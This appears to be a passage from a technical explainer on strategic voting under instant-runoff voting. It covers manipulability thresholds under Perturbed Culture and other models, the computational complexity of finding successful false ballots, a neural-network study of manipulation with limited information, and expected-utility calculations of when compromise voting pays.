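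The first result uses a model called Perturbed Culture, which has a reference ranking (A, B, C and so on) and a number θ (theta) between 0 and 1. Each voter independently adopts the reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise draws one of the m! possible rankings of the m candidates uniformly at random. The model reduces to Impartial Culture when θ is 0 and to unanimity when θ is 1. With five candidates and θ = 0.1, a voter has the reference ranking with probability 10.75 percent and each of the other 119 rankings with probability 0.75 percent. A's expected share of first choices is then 28 percent, against 18 percent for each rival, and A's expected share in a head-to-head contest with any rival is 55 percent.

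Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced the model in 1967 to find out whether majority cycles matter in practice. For any θ above 0, the probability that no Condorcet winner exists tends to 0 as the electorate grows, because A almost certainly beats every other candidate.

### Thresholds for plurality and the runoff

In 2025 Durand proved that plurality, plurality with runoff and IRV each have a critical value of θ. As the number of voters grows, the manipulability rate tends to 1 if θ is below that value and to 0 if θ is above it. Physicists call such a jump a phase transition. In a finite electorate the rate changes smoothly with θ along an S-shaped curve, which becomes steeper as the electorate grows.

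For plurality, the threshold follows from comparing two shares of the electorate. A expects a share θ + (1 − θ)/m of the first choices. Everyone who prefers B to A drew a ranking at random, and half of the random rankings put B above A, so these voters make up (1 − θ)/2 of the electorate. If they all vote for B, B wins when

(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/m, which simplifies to θ < (m − 2)/(3m − 2).

With five candidates, the threshold is 3/13, or about 0.231. At θ = 0.2, 40 percent of voters prefer B to A and A has 36 percent of first choices, so the plan works. At θ = 0.25, only 37.5 percent prefer B to A and A has 40 percent of first choices, so it fails.

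By the law of large numbers, the actual shares in a large random electorate are almost certainly close to these expected shares. Small enough deviations don't reverse a strict inequality, so any strict inequality between expected shares almost certainly holds between the actual shares too.

Under plurality with runoff, B's supporters have to keep A out of the final, since A would beat B there. They must therefore raise both B and some third candidate, C, above A. B gets no first choices from voters who prefer A to B, so B needs more than θ + (1 − θ)/m from the coalition. C already has (1 − θ)/(2m) from those voters and needs more than θ + (1 − θ)/(2m) from the coalition. The coalition has (1 − θ)/2 to distribute, which is enough when

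θ < (m − 3)/(5m − 3).

With five candidates this is 1/11, or about 0.091. Suppose θ is 0.05. A has 24 percent of first choices. The coalition makes up 47.5 percent of the electorate and splits its votes, with 30 percent of the electorate voting for B and 17.5 percent for C. This brings C's total to 27 percent, so A misses the final, where B beats C by 50.8 percent to 49.2.

The coalition has to divide its votes in the right proportions using whole ballots, which can be impossible in a small electorate. Durand illustrates the problem with a rule that gives 7 points for a first place, 6 for a second and none for a third. Three voters rank A, C, B, and five rank B, A, C. A wins with 51 points to B's 35. B's supporters can move A out of second place on some of their ballots, but each change gives 6 points to C. If three of them keep A second, A wins with 39 points, and if only two do, C wins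 with 36. B would win only if about 2.25 of them did. With n voters, rounding to whole ballots changes each share by at most 1/n, so in a large electorate any plan that wins by a clear margin still works.

### Why the threshold for IRV is zero

In any set of k candidates that includes A, the expected share of voters who rank A above all the others is

θ + (1 − θ)/k = 1/k + θ(k − 1)/k.

This exceeds the average share of 1/k whenever θ is above 0, so A is a Super Condorcet Winner in the expected profile. By the law of large numbers, A is almost certainly one in a large random profile too, in which case no coalition can prevent A from winning.

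The runoff plan with θ = 0.05 relied on A having only 24 percent in a field of five. If the coalition casts the same ballots under IRV, D and E drop out first, and A then has 36.7 percent in a field of three. The two remaining rivals cannot both exceed that share.

Any positive θ is enough in the limit, but a very small θ requires a very large electorate. In a set of k candidates, A's expected lead over the average is about θ√(n(k − 1)) standard deviations. This lead is smallest in head-to-head contests (k = 2), where it is about θ√n standard deviations, so these are the contests A is most likely to lose.

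| Voters | A's lead head to head, θ = 0.001 | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 standard deviations | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 standard deviation | 10 | 100 |

When A's expected margin over a given rival is one standard deviation, A loses to that rival about 16 percent of the time, and each such loss makes the election manipulable. With five candidates and θ = 0.01, the chance that A fails any of the conditions for a Super Condorcet Winner is about 0.3 percent at 100,000 voters and negligible at a million. As a rule of thumb, the electorate needs about 10/θ² voters for the limit to be a good approximation, so a million is still too few when θ = 0.001.

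### How quickly the rates converge

Away from the threshold, the rate approaches 0 or 1 exponentially fast. Suppose the shares of all rankings can move by up to ε from their expected values without making the profile manipulable. A standard inequality for sums of independent variables, Hoeffding's, then bounds the manipulability rate by

2 · m! · exp(−2ε²n).

The margin ε is proportional to the distance between θ and the threshold, so the exponent in the bound grows with the square of that distance.

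The bound is very loose. For plurality with four candidates, the threshold is 0.2. At θ = 0.3, the bound guarantees a rate below 1 percent only once there are about 90,000 voters, whereas a normal approximation gives a rate of about one in 60,000 with 1,000 voters.

In Durand's simulations of plurality, the speed of convergence grew with the square of the distance from the threshold at larger distances, but near the threshold it seemed to follow a power of about 1.265. The lower power is probably an effect of the finite electorates. Let p be A's expected share of first choices and q the share of voters who prefer a given rival. The probability that at least as many voters prefer the rival as rank A first falls like (1 − (√p − √q)²)ⁿ, apart from a factor that changes much more slowly. Near the threshold, the rate of this exponential decline is also proportional to the square of the distance.

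Exactly at the threshold, the simulated rates for plurality and the runoff settle at values between 0 and 1 that rise with the number of candidates. Durand conjectures that these limits exist but does not prove it. For IRV, the threshold is Impartial Culture, and de Panafieu and colleagues have since computed the limits for that case.

Some rules have no threshold. Durand constructs a rule that uses plurality when the number of voters is even and the runoff when it is odd. With five candidates and θ between 1/11 and 3/13, its manipulability rate tends to 1 as the electorate grows through even sizes and to 0 as it grows through odd sizes.

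### Comparing rules

Thresholds can differ between rules that share a limiting rate of 1 under Impartial Culture. In July 2026, Durand derived the thresholds for all the standard rules that use rankings.

| Rule | Threshold with m candidates | Five candidates | Limit for many candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plurality with runoff | (m − 3)/(5m − 3) | 1/11 | 1/5 |
| Maximin, Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Young | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
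| Baldwin, Nanson, Kemeny, Dodgson | (m − 2)/(4m − 5) | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| Plurality | (m − 2)/(3m − 2) | 3/13 | 1/3 |
| Black, Slater, Copeland | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Coombs | (m − 1)/(3m − 1) | 2/7 | 1/3 |
| Bucklin | (m − 2)/(2m − 2) | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Kim–Roush | (m − 2)/m | 3/5 | 1 |
| Veto | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The formulas hold from three candidates upwards, except that Slater needs at least four and Copeland at least five. With fewer, their thresholds depend on how they break ties.)

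The rules grouped with Maximin, Baldwin and Black all elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. Burying is the main threat to them. Under Maximin, B's supporters cannot improve B's result against A, which is (1 − θ)/2. They can rank A below C, so that A's only votes against C come from people who rank A above both B and C. These make up θ + (1 − θ)/3 of the electorate. B's result is better than A's worst one if

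(1 − θ)/2 > θ + (1 − θ)/3, or θ < 1/7.

The number of candidates makes no difference, because A's worst result against a single rival is enough to decide the matter.

Baldwin's rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, so losses against several rivals add up. A's share of the vote against B is θ/2 above one half. By burying A, B's supporters can push A's share against each of the other m − 2 candidates to (1 − 4θ)/6 below one half. These losses outweigh A's lead over B when θ is below (m − 2)/(4m − 5). If θ is above 1/4, a majority ranks A above both of any two rivals, so burying cannot make A lose to anyone. Therefore, no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can have a threshold above 1/4. Condorcet-IRV, which is one of these rules, has a threshold of 0 because it too cannot be manipulated when there is a Super Condorcet Winner.

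For Borda, a threshold of 1/2 means that manipulation can succeed even against a candidate with an absolute majority of first choices. With five candidates and θ just below 1/2, A has nearly 60 percent of first choices. About a quarter of voters prefer B to A, and they can still elect B by ranking B first and A last.

The runoff has a lower threshold than Maximin with up to eight candidates, the same threshold with nine, and a higher one with ten or more. A reformer who wants a monotonic rule can choose Maximin. Its threshold of 1/7 is higher than IRV's but well below plurality's when there are five or more candidates.

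### What the thresholds leave out

At θ = 0.3 with five candidates, every rule in the first seven rows of the table has a limiting manipulability rate of 0, so the thresholds give no reason to prefer one to another. The thresholds matter only when comparing the rules across elections that lean by different amounts. If θ varied evenly between 0 and 0.5 from one large five-candidate election to the next, coalitions could manipulate about 46 percent of elections under plurality and 18 percent under the runoff, but almost none under IRV.

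In recorded data, IRV's manipulability rate is low but not zero, so real electorates must differ from this model in more than the size of their lean. Durand's comparison with such data still supports most of the predicted order. The main exceptions are Bucklin, which uses candidates' median ranks, and rules based on last places. Perturbed Culture models the lower ranks oddly, because the extra voters all put the same candidate last. A therefore receives as many last places as B, C or D, and its popularity gives it no advantage over them under veto.

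The threshold also doesn't measure how hard a manipulation would be to organize. Under plurality with θ = 0.1 and a million voters, A leads B by about 100,000 first choices. For B to win, a little over 100,000 people whose favorite is neither A nor B would have to vote for B instead of their favorite. They could all cast the same ballot, but they would make up about a tenth of the electorate.

### A squeezed candidate in the center

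In Perturbed Culture, the extra voters all rank A first, which strengthens A both on first choices and in every head-to-head contest. A centrist may be strong only in head-to-head contests, as M was in the 100-voter election.

Suppose each voter in a larger electorate independently draws a ranking, with probabilities equal to the proportions in that election, where L has 37 percent of first choices, M has 23 and R has 40. With 100 voters, M avoids last place on the first count about 5 percent of the time. With 1,000, the probability is about three in a billion. M is also almost certain to remain the Condorcet winner, whom a majority can elect by compromising, so the manipulability rate tends to 1 as the electorate grows, as it does with the proportions of the nine-member committee.

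The law of large numbers, which protected IRV from manipulation in Perturbed Culture, can also work against it. A larger electorate tends to match its expected proportions more closely, so if IRV is manipulable in those proportions, adding voters makes it more certain that the election is manipulable.

Maximin does better in this electorate, where it elects M. To bring M's worst result under R's 40 percent, R's supporters would have to bury M below L. L would then have at least 49 percent against each rival and would win, which is the result R's supporters like least. If L's supporters bury M below R, they elect R for the same reason. With these proportions, Maximin's rate tends to 0 while IRV's tends to 1, the reverse of what one would expect from their thresholds.

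Enough extra support for M would make IRV resistant to manipulation. Let a share θ of voters rank M first, L second and R third, while the rest draw from the same proportions as before. M then has 0.23 + 0.77θ of the first choices and L has 0.37(1 − θ). M overtakes L when θ reaches 7/57, or about 0.123. Below that value, M drops out first and the rate tends to 1. Above it, M wins, and L's supporters cannot put L back ahead of M because everyone else prefers M to L. R's supporters could at most put L into a final that L would win. The rate therefore tends to 0. IRV still has a phase transition, but its threshold is no longer zero because the other voters are no longer evenly balanced.

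### Mallows, spatial and urn models

The Mallows model also has a single reference ranking, but rankings closer to it are more probable. Each pair of candidates that a voter puts in the opposite order from the reference multiplies the ranking's probability by a fixed factor below 1. Durand reports from a preliminary analysis that IRV's limiting rate again falls to zero with even the slightest concentration around the reference ranking.

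A is a Super Condorcet Winner in the expected profile because its share of first places is above average within every set of candidates that includes it. If a ranking places another member of the set, C, first within the set, swapping A and C puts A first instead and gives a ranking that is closer to the reference and so more probable. A is therefore more likely than any other member to be a voter's favorite within the set. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) proves that with three candidates, the chance that the one at the bottom of the reference ranking becomes the Condorcet winner also falls exponentially fast as the electorate grows.

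Spatial models place voters and candidates on a political map, and each voter prefers nearer candidates. In these models, the manipulability rate can tend to either 0 or 1 as the electorate grows. Suppose voters follow a normal distribution along a line, with M at its center and L and R at equal distances on either side. M is expected to beat both rivals head to head, whatever that distance. If L and R are more than about 0.86 standard deviations from the center, M is also expected to get over a third of the first choices, and the rate tends to 0. If they are closer, M is expected to get the fewest first choices, and the rate tends to 1.

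Durand's 2015 thesis includes simulations with voters along a political spectrum and reports that IRV and Condorcet-IRV have excellent resistance to manipulation overall. This is compatible with the calculation above, because manipulability can be low on average even if some arrangements of candidates are almost always manipulable.

In Impartial Anonymous Culture, the expected share of voters with each ranking varies from election to election. For a large three-candidate electorate, one can first draw the shares of the six rankings at random, with all combinations equally likely, and then let voters draw rankings in those proportions. Each combination makes manipulation either almost certainly possible or almost certainly impossible, so the overall rate tends to the proportion of combinations that make it possible. Slinko cites three-candidate limits of 7/24 for plurality, 3/16 for Copeland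 and about one half for Borda. Lepelley and Valognes found IRV the least manipulable of eight rules in urn models that include both Impartial Anonymous Culture and Impartial Culture.

The results differ for single voters, who can change the outcome only when there is a near-tie. *The Strategy of Single Transferable Vote* (Carrasco, McLennan and colleagues, 2025) compares rules for large electorates under Impartial Anonymous Culture by computing volumes in the space of vote shares. IRV is the least open to individual manipulation with three or four candidates, while plurality and veto are much more open to it than the other rules.

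In the main example, 30 percent of voters rank *a*, *b*, *c*, another 30 percent rank *b* first and split evenly between *a* and *c* for second, and 40 percent rank *c* first. If *b* is eliminated first, *c* wins, and if *a* is eliminated first, *b* wins. A supporter of *a* can compromise by ranking *b* first, which shifts the gap between *a* and *b* by two votes. A supporter of *c* can try pushover by ranking *a* first, which shifts that gap by only one vote.

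With four candidates, voters can change the first elimination less than half as often as the second, when three candidates remain. Carrasco and colleagues conclude that voters could reasonably ignore strategy in every round except the one with three candidates left.

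## How hard it is to compute a successful false ranking

A voter has only a few false rankings to consider in a three-candidate race, but in a race with twenty candidates, changing one ballot can alter an early elimination and, through the transfers, every elimination after it. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick's *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989) suggested that this difficulty might protect elections, because a voter who could gain from a false ballot is no threat if finding it takes more computation than anyone can carry out. IRV has this protection in theory, but it makes very little difference in elections with the usual number of candidates.

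### What Bartholdi and Orlin proved

In *Complexity of Voting*, Endriss (2009) asks whether a manipulator who knows everyone else's ballot can cast a ballot that makes her chosen candidate *c* win.

Under plurality, a voter who wants *c* to win votes for *c*, and if that fails, no other ballot will work. Under the Borda count, she ranks *c* first and fills each lower place with any remaining candidate who can be put there without preventing *c* from winning. If no candidate can fill a place, no ballot will elect *c*. With 20 candidates, this takes at most 190 trials, although there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings. Under IRV, the same procedure can fail at the first step, because a pushover ballot ranks someone other than *c* first.

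A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a yes. Here the evidence is the false ballot, which a computer can check by adding it to the others and running the count to see who wins. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into any of them. A fast method for one would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

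In 1991 Bartholdi and Orlin proved that deciding whether a manipulator has a successful false ranking is NP-complete under the single transferable vote, even with one seat to fill, one manipulator and ballots of equal weight. They also proved that recognizing whether an election violates monotonicity is NP-complete. Endriss points out that the manipulator is deliberately assumed to have complete knowledge. This assumption is unrealistic, but it makes her task easier, so proving the problem hard under it is a stronger result.

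The proof starts from 3-Cover, a problem already known to be NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether, given a collection of sets with three items each, one can choose some of them so that every item appears exactly once. With the items 1 to 6 and the sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the first and last sets contain each item exactly once. Bartholdi and Orlin turn any such problem into an election. If there are *s* sets and *t* items, the election has 5*s* + *t* + 3 candidates, or 24 in this example.

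The proof that IRV is hard to manipulate uses an election in which the other voters' ballots guarantee that one of two candidates wins. The one the manipulator opposes will receive decisive transfers unless several other candidates all stay in the race to block them. Her ballot has to keep the right candidates in, and the rankings that do this correspond to solutions of a puzzle called 3-Cover. A fast way to manipulate IRV would therefore be a fast way to solve 3-Cover. According to Conitzer and Walsh, the result doesn't depend on how officials break ties, because it can be proved using only elections without ties.

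A single ballot can save one candidate from elimination and, when that candidate is later eliminated, transfer to another and save that one too. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, give an extreme case in which the first candidate has one first-choice vote, the second has two, and so on. If ties favor the lower-numbered candidate, the manipulator can postpone any elimination by exactly one round. With ten candidates there are 55 other voters, and she faces a new decision almost every time her ballot becomes free.

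### When there are few candidates

The theorem describes how the work grows as the number of candidates increases without limit. If the number is fixed, a lone manipulator can try every ranking, using a computer to rerun the count for each. There are six rankings with three candidates and 120 with five, as in Denison.

A group has more options because its members can cast different ballots. The 45 supporters of A in the pushover example could divide themselves among the six rankings in about 2.1 million ways. With a fourth candidate, there would be 24 rankings and about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways. For any fixed number of candidates, the number of ways is polynomial in the size of the group, so the problem is technically easy, but nobody could check every possibility in the four-candidate case.

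*On The Complexity of Manipulating Elections* (Coleman and Teague, 2007) shows that the hardness result for IRV holds only if the numbers of voters and candidates are both unbounded, and it provides algorithms for when either is fixed. It is more practical for a coalition to go through the possible elimination orders than the possible ballots. In the pushover example, only two orders end with A as the winner, and A's supporters can bring about only the one in which C is eliminated first.

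With m candidates there are m! elimination orders. For n voters and k manipulators, Coleman and Teague's method takes time of order

m! × (n + mk).

According to De Panafieu and colleagues, the best current exact algorithm for coalitions has a running time of order m! × n, where m is the number of candidates and n is the number of voters. For a fixed number of candidates, the running time grows only in proportion to the electorate.

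A single voter can use a much faster search, which Conitzer and colleagues designed. Their program follows the count and leaves the manipulator's ballot open until a decision matters. If her vote could save the candidate about to drop out, the program explores both possibilities. Saving that candidate ties up her ballot until the candidate does drop out, so at least the next round involves no choice. If T(m) is the largest number of steps with m candidates, then

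T(m) ≤ 2 + T(m − 1) + T(m − 2).

This is nearly the rule that generates the Fibonacci numbers, so the work grows by a factor of about 1.62 with each added candidate.

| Candidates | Elimination orders, m! | One-voter search, about 1.62^m |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 120 | 11 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 123 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 15,127 |

Suppose a computer performs a billion simple steps per second and the constant factors omitted from the formula are small. For a coalition of half a million voters in an electorate of a million, Coleman and Teague's method would take under a second with five candidates, about six hours with ten, and more than 800 million years with twenty. A campaign could shorten the search by ignoring very weak candidates, but it might miss some manipulations.

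The problem becomes hard again when ballots have unequal weight, as at a shareholders' meeting. Conitzer and colleagues prove that coalitional manipulation of IRV is then NP-complete with only three candidates. One reason may be that pushover requires finding a subset of A's supporters whose weights add up to the right total, which can be hard. Public elections lack this protection because every ballot counts the same.

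### Typical elections

NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, so the problem could still be easy to solve for most elections, even with many candidates. Walsh tested this in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*. He improved the one-voter search by making it stop once it found a successful ballot and abandon any branch in which the chosen candidate was eliminated. He then generated elections under Impartial Culture with up to 128 voters and 128 candidates, mostly 1,000 for each combination of sizes. For each election, he checked whether one manipulator could elect a randomly chosen candidate.

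The table shows average results for elections with equal numbers of voters and candidates. A node is one point in the count that the program has to examine.

| Voters and candidates, each | Nodes, Conitzer and colleagues' search | Nodes, Walsh's search | Time, Walsh's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 4 | under 0.01 seconds |
| 32 | 570 | 55 | 0.09 seconds |
| 64 | 14,676 | 963 | 3 seconds |
| 128 | 8,429,800 | 159,221 | 177 seconds |

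Even the largest problems took only about three minutes on an ordinary desktop computer of the 2000s. When Walsh held the number of voters fixed and added candidates, the work grew by a factor of only about 1.008 per candidate. It grew somewhat faster in the table, where the numbers of voters and candidates rise together, but the factor between 64 and 128 candidates was still only about 1.08. Both factors are far below the worst case of 1.62, which would mean more than 10²⁶ steps for 128 candidates.

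The search was easier still when voters resembled one another, with a growth factor of 1.001 per candidate in an urn model. Walsh found similar results with ballots drawn from two real decisions, a ranking of 32 trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft by ten teams of scientists and a choice by a faculty hiring committee at the University of California, Irvine. The search was slow only with many voters and many candidates, when a single voter had very little chance of changing the result. An earlier version, *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009), conjectures that the problem may be easy for a single manipulator in any election with at most a hundred voters and a hundred candidates.

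This evidence is weaker for coalitions. In Walsh's study, all members of a coalition cast the same ballot, so they cannot split their votes as the pushover strategy requires. Coleman and Teague tested a quick heuristic for finding a manipulation and concluded that the heuristic would not usually be effective.

Conitzer and Walsh describe another shortcut, by Conitzer and Sandholm, which starts by giving the manipulators arbitrary ballots and finding the winner. Then, for each other candidate, it has every manipulator rank that candidate first and the original winner last. The shortcut finds compromises easily. But in the pushover example, if all 45 of A's supporters rank A first and C last, C still wins, so the shortcut doesn't find the plan that would elect A. A coalition that has to divide its ballots among dozens of candidates may therefore face a hard problem in practice as well as in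 theory.

### Manipulating a single round

A lone voter in a large electorate needs even less computation than the fast search. Carrasco and colleagues argue that one vote so rarely changes any round that its chance of changing two is negligible. They therefore consider Bartholdi and Orlin's result largely irrelevant to large elections, and write that complexity "diminishes significantly" when one considers only elections that are manipulable in a single round.

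They don't prove a running time, but one is easy to derive. With ten candidates, a computer has to follow at most nine counts. In one, the manipulator's ballot saves nobody from elimination. In each of the others, it saves the candidate about to drop out in a different one of the eight rounds before the last. With m candidates there are at most m − 1 counts, so the running time is polynomial in the number of candidates as well as the number of voters.

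Their own figures support the single-round assumption. Under Impartial Anonymous Culture with n voters and m candidates, the number of tallies that one voter can manipulate through a single round grows like n^(m!−2), while the number involving several rounds grows at most like n^(m!−3). Manipulations through several rounds are therefore at most a share of order 1/n of the total. Under Impartial Culture, where near-ties are more common, this share is of order 1/√n. For a million voters, that is about one in a thousand, ignoring constants that could be large when there are many candidates.

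(The March 2025 draft also includes a theorem that the probability of manipulation falls exponentially with the number of voters. This contradicts the same paper's count of tallies, which implies a decline like 1/n.)

The assumption fails for coalitions. In the earlier election with 2,400 voters, the 33 manipulators changed two successive rounds. A coalition larger than the typical vote gaps between candidates can regularly change more than one round. With four candidates, though, there are only 24 elimination orders to check.

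### Manipulating with limited information

All these methods require everyone else's ballots as input. Before the election a manipulator has at best a poll, and first choices alone may not show who would win if everyone voted sincerely. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (de Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) proves that, with n voters and m candidates, finding the IRV winner can require voters to transmit on the order of n(log m)² bits, compared with n log m for plurality.

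Uncertainty can also make the computation harder. Conitzer and colleagues show that, under weak assumptions, a rule that is hard for weighted coalitions to manipulate is also hard for a single voter with an unweighted ballot who knows only the probabilities of the other ballots. Those probabilities must allow for correlated votes, so that a block of people who always vote alike can act as one heavily weighted voter. This is another worst-case result, and a voter could settle for a ballot that does well on average.

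Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested whether neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting numerical weights, could learn to choose such ballots. They trained more than 100,000 networks in 26 sizes. Each network represented one voter in an election with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, under one of eight voting rules. It received the voter's utility for each candidate and one of six kinds of information about the electorate, and it output a ranking for the voter to submit.

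| Information | In the election with L, M and R |
|---|---|
| First-choice counts | L 37, M 23, R 40 |
| Order of the first-choice counts | R, L, M |
| Head-to-head winners | M beats L and R; R beats L |
| Head-to-head margins | M over L by 26, M over R by 20, R over L by 2 |
| Margins in order of size | M over L, M over R, R over L |
| Sincere winner | R |

Holliday and colleagues trained the networks on elections in which the best possible ballots were known. They then measured the average gain over sincere voting, as a fraction of the difference between the voter's utilities for her best and worst candidates. The gain could be negative if a false ballot backfired. For comparison, they calculated the gain of an ideal manipulator who saw every ballot. They generated some elections by drawing utilities independently at random, some by placing voters and candidates on a two-dimensional political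 map, and some from a Mallows model.

The networks manipulated Borda easily, even when given only the winner of each head-to-head contest, and smaller networks were sufficient for Borda than for some other rules. IRV was quite resistant to manipulation with limited information, although an ideal manipulator gained more under IRV than under some of the other rules. With six candidates, networks given only the first-choice counts could not manipulate IRV profitably.

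Minimax (also called Maximin) and Split Cycle, which ignores the weakest majority in each cycle, were the rules most resistant to manipulation overall. Networks that knew only the sincere winner achieved 30 to 40 percent of the ideal manipulator's gain under IRV, but gained almost nothing or lost under these two rules. Under IRV, a voter who learns that her least favorite candidate is about to win can't get a worse result by changing her ballot, and ranking her second choice first is an obvious change to try.

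Part of IRV's resistance may come from how the study divides information. To compromise deliberately, L's supporters need to know that M is last in first-choice votes, and that M would beat R but L would not. The first two rows of the table give them only the first-choice information, and the next three give only the head-to-head results, but a campaign could ask about both in the same poll. The study also leaves out coalitions and gives the networks exact facts about the electorate, whereas a real poll has sampling error. Its results suggest that partial knowledge is less useful under IRV than under Borda, but they don't show how well an informed campaign would do in a large election.

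The study gives another reason not to rely on worst-case hardness. Manipulating Nanson's rule is also NP-complete when the number of candidates can grow, but the networks learned to benefit from manipulating it in two of the three models.

### Which difficulty could deter a voter or a campaign

Worst-case hardness should deter hardly anyone when there are ten or fewer candidates, and a single voter's computation is typically easy even with far more. The most likely exception is a campaign that has to divide its supporters' ballots in a very large field. Voters without a computer may still find the reasoning too difficult, and de Panafieu and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that this can discourage them. But a campaign can do the calculation once and tell its supporters how to vote.

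Lack of information is a more serious obstacle, and a faster computer does not help. In a large electorate with the same proportions as the pushover example, B trails C by 3 percentage points on first choices. A perfectly random poll of 1,000 voters would measure that gap with a standard error of about 2.3 points, so about one poll in ten would put B ahead of C. C's lead over A in the last round is only 2 points, so about one poll in four would show A winning, and A's supporters would then see no reason to manipulate.

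In the election with L, M and R, the same poll would almost certainly show that M could beat R and that M had the fewest first choices. L's supporters could therefore see that a compromise would work. But about one poll in four would show L beating R, so they could not be sure they needed to compromise.

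## What a voter expects to gain without knowing how others will vote

A supporter of L who has seen such a poll has to gamble on whether L would lose to R. The manipulability rate leaves this gamble out, because it measures regret once all the ballots are known. A voter's incentive to compromise depends on what they believe before the count. L's supporters have no such incentive if they are wrongly confident that L will beat R, even though the profile is manipulable. They may have a good reason to compromise in an election that turns out to be immune.

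Holliday and Pacuit (2019) point out in *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* that much of the theory assumes a strategic voter knows how everyone else will vote. They study voters who are unsure which rule will decide the election, and find that this uncertainty can reduce or remove the incentive to misreport preferences. For a voter who knows the rule but not the other ballots, the usual standard is expected utility. In *Who votes more strategically?*, Eggers and Vivyan (2019) define the tactical voting incentive under plurality as the expected utility of the best insincere vote minus that of a sincere vote. The same definition works for IRV with rankings in place of votes.

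### Every way one ballot can matter

With three candidates, a ballot can change the winner at two points in an IRV count. In the last round it can decide a near-tie between the finalists, and there are three possible pairs of finalists. At the first elimination it can decide a near-tie for last place, but this matters only if the two possible finals have different winners. Suppose A and B are nearly tied for last place and C is sure of reaching the final. There are three cases to consider:

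- If both A and B would beat C, the ballot decides between A and B.
- If only A would beat C, it decides between A and C.
- If only B would beat C, it decides between B and C.

(If both would lose to C, C wins anyway.) The same three cases exist for each pair, so there are nine pivotal events at the first elimination and three in the last round. The expected gain from a false ballot is the sum, over all twelve events, of

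probability of the event × (utility of the winner with the false ballot − utility of the winner with the sincere one).

The earlier formula for L's supporter included only near-ties between L and M for last place. The full sum also includes final rounds between L and M, where a ballot ranking M first counts against L, and near-ties that involve R.

*pivotprobs*, a software package by the political scientist Andrew Eggers, calculates these probabilities. One of its examples has 15,000 voters and the following expected shares.

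| Ranking | Expected share of voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30% |
| A, C, B | 5% |
| B, A, C | 20% |
| B, C, A | 15% |
| C, A, B | 10% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

On these shares, A and B each have 35 percent of first choices and C has 30. B would beat A by 55 to 45 and C by 65 to 35, and A would beat C by 55 to 45.

The voter's beliefs about the shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard model for uncertain shares that add up to 1, with a precision of 85, so she knows roughly as much as someone who has seen 85 randomly chosen ballots. Her estimate of A's first-choice share has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

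### When compromise pays

Each voter gets a utility of 1 if her favorite wins, *v* if her second choice wins and 0 if her last choice wins. A voter whose true ranking is A, B, C considers submitting B, A, C instead. The table shows how often this would change the winner.

| Near-tie | Effect of the false ballot | Chance per million elections | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B in the last round | B wins instead of A | 200 | −(1 − v) |
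| B and C for last place, only B would beat A | B wins instead of A | 100 | −(1 − v) |
| A and B for last place, both would beat C | B wins instead of A | 78 | −(1 − v) |
| A and B for last place, only B would beat C | B wins instead of C | 78 | +v |
| B and C for last place, both would beat A | B wins instead of C | 8 | +v |
| A and C for last place, only A would beat B | B wins instead of A | 1 | −(1 − v) |
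| B and C for last place, only C would beat A | A wins instead of C | 1 | +1 |

The other events either affect both ballots alike or have a combined chance below one in ten million. (The chances allow for the fact that the switch moves the gap between A and B by two votes, but every other gap by only one.)

The false ballot changes the winner from A to B in about 379 elections per million and from C to B in about 86. If the voter values A at 1 and C at 0, the false ballot therefore helps her on average only if she values B above about 0.81. If she values B halfway between A and C, she does better on average by voting sincerely.

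The same calculation gives a different result for a voter with the ranking C, B, A. Her favorite, C, is in much the same position as L, since it would probably lose the last round even if it got there. The near-tie that matters most to her is between B and C for last place when only B would beat A. Her false ballot has a 200 in a million chance of electing B instead of A in this way. Adding up all the events for her and for two possible pushover votes gives these changes in each candidate's wins.

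| True ranking | False ballot | A's wins per million | B's wins per million | C's wins per million | Pays if second choice is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, A, C | −378 | +466 | −87 | 0.81 |
| C, B, A | B, C, A | −236 | +296 | −60 | 0.20 |
| A, B, C | C, A, B | −37 | −30 | +67 | never |
| A, C, B | C, A, B | −37 | −27 | +64 | 0.58 |

C's supporter therefore expects to gain from compromising if she rates B halfway between her best and worst candidates. Her expected gain is 0.000088, on a scale where 1 is the difference in utility between those two. With 1.5 million voters and the same beliefs about the shares, the gain would be about a hundred times smaller, but the thresholds in the last column would stay the same.

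Pushover makes both A and B win less often, so a supporter of A who ranks C last cannot expect to gain from it. The tactic is to put C first on the ballot so that A faces C in the last round instead of B, since A would probably beat C but lose to B. In about 100 elections per million, such a ballot keeps C in the race at B's expense and lets A win. But the ballot still counts for C in the last round (see the package's code in *R/standalone_monte_carlo_methods.R*), and in about 94 elections per million it makes C win a close final against A. It also gives A one vote fewer when A is close to elimination. For the few supporters of A who rank B last, C is an acceptable second choice, and the ballot works partly as a compromise.

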